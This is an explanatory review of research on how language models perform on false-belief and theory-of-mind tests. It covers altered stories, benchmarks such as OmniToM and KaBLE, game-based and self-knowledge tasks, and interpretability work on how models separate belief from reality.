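Rewording the stories lowered davinci-003's score by 30 points, and adding true-belief controls lowered it by another 40. Most of its original success is therefore no evidence of whether it tracked beliefs. GPT-4 did much better, solving 90 per cent of the container tasks and 60 per cent of the transfer tasks. Kosinski compared its total score with that of six-year-olds.

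He also replied to Ullman, who had altered only two of the 40 tasks. He argued that a few chosen failures don't show how often a model fails, and that a failure can have an irrelevant cause. Some underprivileged children once got an intelligence-test question wrong because they didn't know what a regatta was. Similarly, davinci-003 might have failed the transparent-bag task because it didn't understand transparency.

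Kosinski is right that eight examples can't establish a failure rate, but Ullman didn't need a failure rate to show that the model's success was fragile. The reply about transparency doesn't cover the stories in which Sam can't read or the question is about Mark. But some of Ullman's items have a different flaw. The altered cat stories keep a sentence saying that John doesn't know what happened in the room while he was away, or, in the last story, that neither man knows. In the version where Mark has phoned John about the move and John believes him, this sentence points towards the old answer, and a careful human reader might hesitate.

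### What the altered stories measure

Shapira and colleagues made the alterations systematic, with up to four for each of Kosinski's original stories. Their title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up the questioner's unintended cues. On the transfer stories, GPT-4 correctly answered 97.5 per cent of the original false-belief questions, 83 per cent when someone had told the character about the move, and 69 per cent when the question was about the person who had moved the object. It scored zero both when the containers were transparent and when "in" became "on". An older model, davinci-002, scored 67 per cent with the transparent containers and 71 per cent with "on". With only 73 examples across the five kinds of story, the exact figures are rough, but a fall to zero is hard to attribute to chance.

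GPT-4's success on Kosinski's controls is compatible with its failure here, because the controls state that Sam opens the bag and looks inside. With a transparent container, the model has to infer that she can see the contents. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why newer models did worse. People seldom write down the obvious, so models may learn to predict surprising endings. Training to be helpful may also lead a model to give weight to every detail, including a label that no longer matters.

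Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to find the missing step by supplying one inference at a time. In their example, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream with a label that says "jam". She reads the label and is delighted, and the model has to choose which of the two she loves eating. They ran 14 such scenarios 20 times each:

| What the story adds | GPT-4's correct answers |
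|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
| Anna looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks at it and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks at it and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks at it and recognises what is inside | 90% |

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, read this as support for the view that such failures come from a poor grasp of the physical world. A language model has never seen a transparent bag, so it may not realise that people can see through one. But that is the one inference that made no difference when Pi and colleagues spelled it out. What GPT-4 seems to have missed is that a person who looks at ice cream knows it is ice cream. That step leads from what someone sees to what she believes, so it is part of theory of mind and not of physics. The transparent-container items therefore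 do seem to test belief, at least for GPT-4. (Kosinski's remark about transparency concerned davinci-003, which Pi and colleagues did not test.)

The 90 per cent is also less impressive than it looks, because telling the model that Anna recognises what is inside practically states her belief. GPT-4 could use her belief when the story supplied it, but was much worse at inferring it from what she could see, the ability a false-belief test is supposed to measure.

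### A checklist for a new test

1. *Contamination: could the model have learned the answers in training?* Kosinski had an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis write new stories in August 2021, just before the training data of the models he tested ended. New names and objects are not enough if the plot is the familiar one, so at least some items should need a different kind of answer. Publication also uses a test up. Ullman's transparent bag is now well known, and a model that gets it right today may simply have read about it. The best protection is to keep some items private and to write new alterations for each round of testing.

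2. *Controls: what would a model score if it ignored beliefs?* A tester can work this out before running any model, as in the workshop example. Every false-belief story needs a true-belief control that differs only in what the character knows. Results should show accuracy on false beliefs separately, and how often the model got a whole set right.

3. *Human baseline: did people take the same test under the same rules?* Kosinski compared GPT-4 with children from 178 earlier studies, but he acknowledges that his scoring was stricter than theirs usually was. If GPT-4's errors were independent, its 75 per cent would correspond to getting about 98 per cent of individual sentences right. Kim and colleagues gave graduate students the same instructions as the models, though the students completed only 32 sets. A baseline also helps to find bad items. People averaged about 85 per cent on ToMBench,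 according to Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*, so either some questions are hard for adults or the official answers are debatable.

4. *Format effects: does the answer survive a change of form?* Ullman had to correct an early version of his paper because an accidental double space had changed GPT-3.5's answer about what Sam loves eating from popcorn to chocolate. In *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024), most models gave consistent answers when the options changed places, but some, such as Mixtral-8x7B, became inconsistent when the label and the contents did. A tester should therefore vary the order, the wording and the type of question, and sample each answer several times. Asking a model to reason step by step may also raise its score, by 3 or 4 points on ToMi in Shapira and colleagues' tests, so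 a fair comparison between models needs the same prompt for all of them.

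## What language models' results on false-belief tests show

Leading language models now answer the standard Sally-Anne question about as well as people do, so researchers have turned to harder tasks. A model may have to list everyone's beliefs, act on them, recognise that its own information is out of date, or respond to a user who is wrong. Results differ widely between tasks, and findings about one generation of models often don't apply to the next.

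### Reconstructing who believes what

A model can answer a false-belief question correctly and still misunderstand the rest of the story. For example, it may correctly predict that Sally will look in the basket, but wrongly conclude that Sally thinks Anne believes the marble is in the box. In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) use a similar example to argue that a test should have models state the characters' beliefs directly.

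The benchmark, from May 2026, has 895 short stories from ToMBench and 22,343 labelled entries, about 25 per story. Roughly a third are facts about the story, and the rest are characters' beliefs. In the first task, a model reads a story and lists the facts and the characters' beliefs. In the second, it receives the finished list and labels each entry in seven ways.

To score the lists, the researchers use two measures. *Precision* is the share of the model's entries that match the reference list, and *recall* is the share of the reference entries that the model found. A model could get perfect precision by listing one obvious fact, or high recall by listing everything it can think of. The *F1 score* is high only if both are high:

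F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the reference list has 25 entries and the model writes 20, of which 14 match, precision is 70 per cent, recall is 56 per cent and F1 is about 62 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best F1, 61.63 per cent, which is close to this example.

Models did better at labelling. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average, 85.95 per cent:

| What the label records | Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy |
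|---|---|
| How deeply the belief is nested | 96% |
| Whether it is true in the story | 85% |
| Whether the information is private, shared or public | 71% |
| Whether the story states the belief or the reader must infer it | 88% |
| What it is about, such as a location or an emotion | 86% |
| How the character came to believe it | 84% |
| Any special context, such as deception | 92% |

The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because most entries have no special context and a model that always answered "neutral" would also score about 92 per cent. The third figure is more informative. No model scored above 75 per cent at identifying who has the information, which a reader needs to know to work out who is mistaken.

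The F1 scores are hard to interpret as absolute numbers because a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the reference lists. Bawatneh and colleagues chose Claude by comparing its output with human annotations of 21 other stories, where its F1 was about 73 per cent. F1 is the same whichever list is used as the reference, so the human annotators would also have scored about 73 per cent against Claude's lists. A score of 62 per cent looks much better compared with 73 than with 100. Another model, GPT-5, decided which entries matched. When Llama 3.3 70B did the matching instead, scores rose by 14 to 19 points, although the ranking of the models stayed much the same.

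The pattern of errors is probably more reliable than the scores. Models were better at identifying the facts of a story than who believed what. Some answered every ordinary question about a story correctly but also listed an absent character as knowing what had happened. Gemma 3 27B had the reverse pattern, coming second of nine models at listing beliefs and last at answering questions. False-belief stories were often among the easier ones, and models had more trouble with hints, jokes and sarcasm.

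### Whether the statistics of language are enough

A language model learns from text which words tend to follow which. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) asked how far these statistics can account for false-belief reasoning. They tested 41 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families.

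In their stories, someone moves John's book while he watches or while he is away. Each story ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "John thinks the book is in the", and the researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to the two places. They used 12 scenarios with 16 versions each, which also varied the order in which the places appeared.

In 14 of the 41 models, John's presence or absence significantly changed the probabilities, always in the right direction. The best models were right 74.5 per cent of the time and the average was 56.4 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Of the 613 people who each completed one story, about 82.7 per cent were right. Each model's probabilities predicted people's answers less well alone than when combined with whether John had been present, so the probabilities had not captured everything that people were responding to.

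These results show that some sensitivity to beliefs can come from text alone, and they don't rule out that all of it could. Accuracy rose by about 8 points for every tenfold increase in a model's size, and the largest models in the main analysis had only about 32 billion parameters. Trott and colleagues limit their conclusions to the models they tested, which didn't include the leading closed ones.

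People and models both favoured the book's old location more when the sentence began "John thinks" than when it began "John looks for". The effect in people was close to the models' average, so the statistics of language could explain it. People often use "thinks" for beliefs that are doubtful or false. Using "thinks" in a test question therefore makes false-belief stories slightly easier and true-belief controls slightly harder.

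### Acting on what someone else believes

Suppose a shopper takes a sealed carton of sour milk to the till. A model may recognise that she doesn't know the milk is sour and still predict that she will complain instead of paying. *SimpleToM* (2024) tests for this by asking what a character knows, what she will do, and whether what she did was reasonable. It covers 21 models, from small open ones to GPT-5, and reports a gap between inferring a mental state when asked about it and applying that inference without being prompted.

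In 2025 Matthew Riemer and colleagues made the broader criticism that theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken for language models. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) explains that Riemer's group distinguishes *literal* theory of mind, predicting what others think or do, from *functional* theory of mind, using those predictions to make good decisions. Most benchmarks test only prediction, on the assumption that anyone who predicts another player's move correctly will also adapt to it. That assumption may be fair for people but not for language models. Models did much worse in a repeated game where they had to adapt.

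Some newer models do adapt to their opponents. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play an employee who chooses each round whether to work or shirk, against an employer who chooses whether to inspect. The employer was an algorithm that anticipated the employee's expectations. GPT-4.1 earned an average of 18.5, which rose to 27.8 when the researchers made it predict the employer's move before choosing. GPT-5 earned 26.6 without that help. Neither the 27.8 nor the 26.6 differed significantly from the scores of 67 people. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned to suit its opponent, and did better than people.

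But a higher payoff doesn't always mean that a model understands its opponent better. The instruction to predict also raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's payoff, from 14.2 to 22.4, although its predictions were worse than chance. Groups that changed their choice more often tended to earn more, so the instruction may have helped partly by making the models less repetitive.

Rocca and colleagues' own test, from July 2026, requires coordination without communication. Two copies of a model each get a profession and the same four words, and they win if they choose the same word. In one game, a tailor and a surgeon choose among *bicycle*, *scalpel*, *fabric* and *stitches*. The expected answer depends on who knows the other's profession:

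| Who knows the other's profession | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Stitches | It suits both professions |
| Only the tailor | Scalpel | The surgeon can go only by her own profession, and the tailor knows this |
| Neither | Bicycle | It favours neither profession |

Both players know who knows what. Fourteen models played ten scenarios with each of three prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word nearly every time in the first two conditions. When one player lacked information, most of the other models chose it in only 20 to 30 per cent of games. They usually failed because the informed player didn't allow for the other's ignorance. When neither player knew, nearly every model failed unless the prompt told it to consider what the other player knew, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled.

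The last condition is also the least convincing. The players don't know how the researchers chose the words, and to a surgeon, *fabric* and *bicycle* are equally unrelated to her work. She might even guess from *fabric* that her partner is a tailor. Without human results, it isn't clear that sensible players would choose *bicycle*. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, so the words fit its own associations, but that can't explain why it switched from *stitches* to *scalpel* when only the players' knowledge changed. The test is about ignorance rather than false belief, since neither player believes anything untrue about the other. Rocca and colleagues suggest adding deception later.

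### Recognising that one's own information is out of date

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, March 2026) puts the model itself in Sally's position. The model plays a text game with a teammate and two opponents. Players put objects in containers, move them, and enter or leave the room. At the end of a turn, the model learns which player must name the contents of a container. A correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before the answer, the model can ask someone what is in the container, tell someone what is in it, or pass. Asking and telling each carry a half-point penalty, and passing carries none.

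The model should tell its teammate about any change he has missed, and pass if he already has the right answer. In the self-knowledge task, the model puts a stapler in a bag and leaves the room while others, including its teammate, stay behind. When it then has to name the contents of the bag, it is expected to ask its teammate.

Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024, with and without a *reasoning trace*, text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Without a reasoning trace, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any task. Several newer ones did as well as ten human volunteers on tasks about other players, but no model did notably better than chance on tasks about self-knowledge. With a reasoning trace, the best models were nearly perfect on every task.

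Two control experiments help to locate the problem. In one, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed. In the other, he kept the story but asked about these things directly. The averages are for models answering without a trace:

| | Choosing an action | Choosing an action, with everyone's knowledge listed | Answering a direct question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own knowledge | 53% | 92% | 62% |
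| The teammate's knowledge | 89% | 98% | 95% |
| The teammate's true or false belief | 64% | 97% | 99.7% (false beliefs only) |

In the last row, the direct question covered only false beliefs, so a model could do well by assuming that the teammate was wrong. The action task also included true beliefs, where the usual mistake was to tell the teammate something he already believed. Part of the very large apparent gap between knowing and acting may therefore come from a habit of volunteering information. But the models scored high when everyone's knowledge was listed, which shows that they understood the rules and could act on a belief once they knew it.

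Passing in the self-knowledge task isn't always a mistake either. Asking guarantees a correct answer but loses half a point, so it yields 0.5. The expected score for passing equals the probability that the stapler is still in the bag. To maximize her score, a player should therefore pass if she thinks that probably nobody has replaced it. Human players mostly asked anyway, perhaps because they expected something to have changed.

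The direct questions are better evidence because costs don't affect the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 were each right about their own knowledge only 52.5 per cent of the time, though both were almost always right about the teammate's. They could work out that a player who leaves the room misses what happens there, but they didn't reliably apply this to themselves, which is the same mistake Sally makes when she assumes the marble is still where she left it.

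It is less clear why a reasoning trace helps. Models succeeded more often when their traces referred to the player as "I" rather than "you", but only up to a certain frequency of "I". Traces that used "I" very often tended to contain repeated claims to know the answer.

### Users who are wrong

When a user holds a false belief, an assistant has to recognise what he believes without accepting it, and may also need to correct him. In *Belief in the Machine* (2024), Suzgun and colleagues tested this recognition with a new benchmark, KaBLE. It has 13,000 questions in 13 tasks that separate belief, knowledge and fact. In one task, a user states a belief and the model has to confirm that he holds it. If he says he believes that the earth is flat, the correct answer to "Do I believe that the earth is flat?" is yes.

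The 2024 models confirmed such false beliefs in the first person only 54.4 per cent of the time, but scored 80.7 per cent on beliefs in the third person. An inability to represent false beliefs would have affected both scores. Because the user himself had made the claim, the models may have answered whether it was true instead of whether he believed it. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (August 2026), a follow-up, examines this possibility by comparing 18 verbs for expressing a belief, and instructions that require, permit or forbid fact-checking. As its title indicates, success depends on the phrasing, so a single percentage can't represent how well a model separates beliefs from facts.

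*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models correct a user's mistaken information. In each of 500 examples, a simulated user sends a paragraph full of information that contains one error and makes no explicit request. Another model, o3, scores the reply. The 25 models earned an average of 39.6 per cent of the available marks, and xAI's models did best with 50.6 per cent. These scores don't show what share of the errors the models corrected. Models from the other developers typically neither mentioned the error nor repeated it.

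So models seem to object to false beliefs when they should only acknowledge them, and ignore them when an objection would help. This may be because the false claim is the subject of the question in KaBLE but only one detail among many in HumanAgencyBench. HumanAgencyBench also doesn't show whether a model noticed the error and kept quiet or didn't notice it. Asking the same model separately whether the claim is true would distinguish these two cases, as neutral questions do in tests of honesty.

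### How belief and reality come apart inside a model

If a capable model is told that Anna believes a cup is blue but it is really red, it will answer "blue" when asked about Anna's belief and "red" when asked about the cup. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, July 2026) reports that the model uses the same kind of storage for both colours and separates them when it answers the question.

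As a language model reads a text, it represents each word as a long list of numbers called *activations*. Steele and colleagues look for a small component of the activations that controls the model's answer. They run the model on two stories and copy a candidate component from one run into the other, leaving everything else the same. If the answer changes from "blue" to "red", the component controls the colour.

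They found a *value slot*, which holds a colour, and two *routers*, which act when the model reaches the end of the question. One router makes the model answer with the believed colour and the other with the true one. Several interventions support this account:

| What the researchers did | What happened |
|---|---|
| Found the slot using questions about belief, then changed it during questions about reality, and the reverse | It had 87 to 95 per cent of its usual effect |
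| Copied the belief router from a story about another object in another colour | The model switched from the true colour to the one Anna believed in, and never gave the other story's colour |
| Used one router to do the other's job | It had at most 28 per cent of the effect, and usually far less |
| Removed the belief router from OLMo 2 7B | Correct answers about belief fell from 96 per cent to zero |
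| Removed the reality router from the same model | Correct answers about reality fell from 100 per cent to 2 |

The second row is the most informative. After the router was copied from the other story, the model gave the colour that Anna believed in the current story. If the router stored a colour, the model would have given the other story's colour, so the router selects between colours without storing one. The removals show that the model relies on the routers in normal use.

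The model stores the colour in the same slot whether the story states a belief or the model has to infer it. In the inferred version, two people paint a cup different colours and an observer sees only one of them. When Steele and colleagues changed which painter the observer saw, the model changed its answer about the observer's belief in about 99 per cent of cases. They also varied the order of events and always mentioned two colours, so a model couldn't succeed by repeating the last colour mentioned or the only one.

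Steele and colleagues summarise earlier work that found information about characters' beliefs inside models. Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed that a simple classifier could read a character's belief from a model's activations, and that altering the activations changed the model's answers. Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) found information about reality in the earliest layers and information about characters' beliefs in the middle ones. Prakash and colleagues (2026) described a *lookback*, in which a model asked about a belief goes back to what the character could see. Steele and colleagues think the lookback fills the slot when a belief has to be inferred, while a stated belief goes in directly.

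A classifier can read information from a model's activations that the model may not use for its answer. In one of Steele and colleagues' models, a classifier could tell perfectly from the colour word's activations whether the word came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality. Yet changing the slot at that word affected both kinds of answer almost equally. A detector that reads beliefs from activations could therefore be accurate and still miss what determines the model's behaviour.

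These experiments used models with 7 or 14 billion parameters and short, formulaic stories, mostly about colours. They didn't test whether a model can predict what a character will do. They also concern beliefs a model attributes to other people, so they don't show how to find a model's own false beliefs.

### Real tracking, partial tracking or shortcuts

When Ackerman lengthened his scenarios with irrelevant events, models that had done well without a reasoning trace did about as well as before. They did worse when he added changes in what a player knew or believed, as one would expect if they were keeping track of beliefs. These results are hard to explain if models succeed only through shortcuts, such as matching a new story to familiar ones. Steele and colleagues' interventions are also hard to reconcile with shortcuts, at least for the simple stories they used. Shortcuts remain a good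 explanation for many older results and for some weaker models.

The opposite view, that models track beliefs in general, is hard to reconcile with the self-knowledge results, because a general ability to work out what someone missed should apply to the model as well as to its teammate. The view is also hard to reconcile with models that answer every question about a story correctly but credit an absent character with knowledge of what happened.

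An intermediate view is that models track beliefs, but only in some formats or for some kinds of question. This fits most of the evidence, partly because it is vague enough to fit almost any result. The view needs a way to predict which formats will cause errors, and format alone can't explain the difference between self and others. In Ackerman's direct questions, the stories and one-word answers had the same form whether the question was about the teammate or the model itself, yet average accuracy was 95 per cent for the teammate and 62 per cent for the model.

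Models that answer without a reasoning trace seem to track beliefs only partially, and they are particularly weak on questions about their own knowledge. The case for a more general ability is stronger for the best models with a trace, because they did nearly perfectly on all of Ackerman's tasks. But those scenarios are short and have definite answers. A trace could also help by letting the model write down who saw what and then apply a rule, without tracking beliefs as it reads.

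The age of the models limits all three readings:

| Study | Most recent or most capable models tested |
|---|---|
| Bawatneh and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro and, for labelling only, GPT-5 |
| Trott and colleagues | Open models, mostly small or medium-sized |
| Sohail and colleagues | GPT-5 |
| Rocca and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Ackerman | The Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 series |
| Sturgeon and colleagues | GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 |
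| Steele and colleagues | Open models with 7 or 14 billion parameters, for the interventions |

None of these results measures the frontier models of late 2026. Models without a reasoning trace went from chance to human level on some of Ackerman's tasks within about a year, so the older failures are weak evidence about what current models can't do. The self-knowledge failure may last longer, because newer or more capable models did not tend to do better unless they could reason in writing first.
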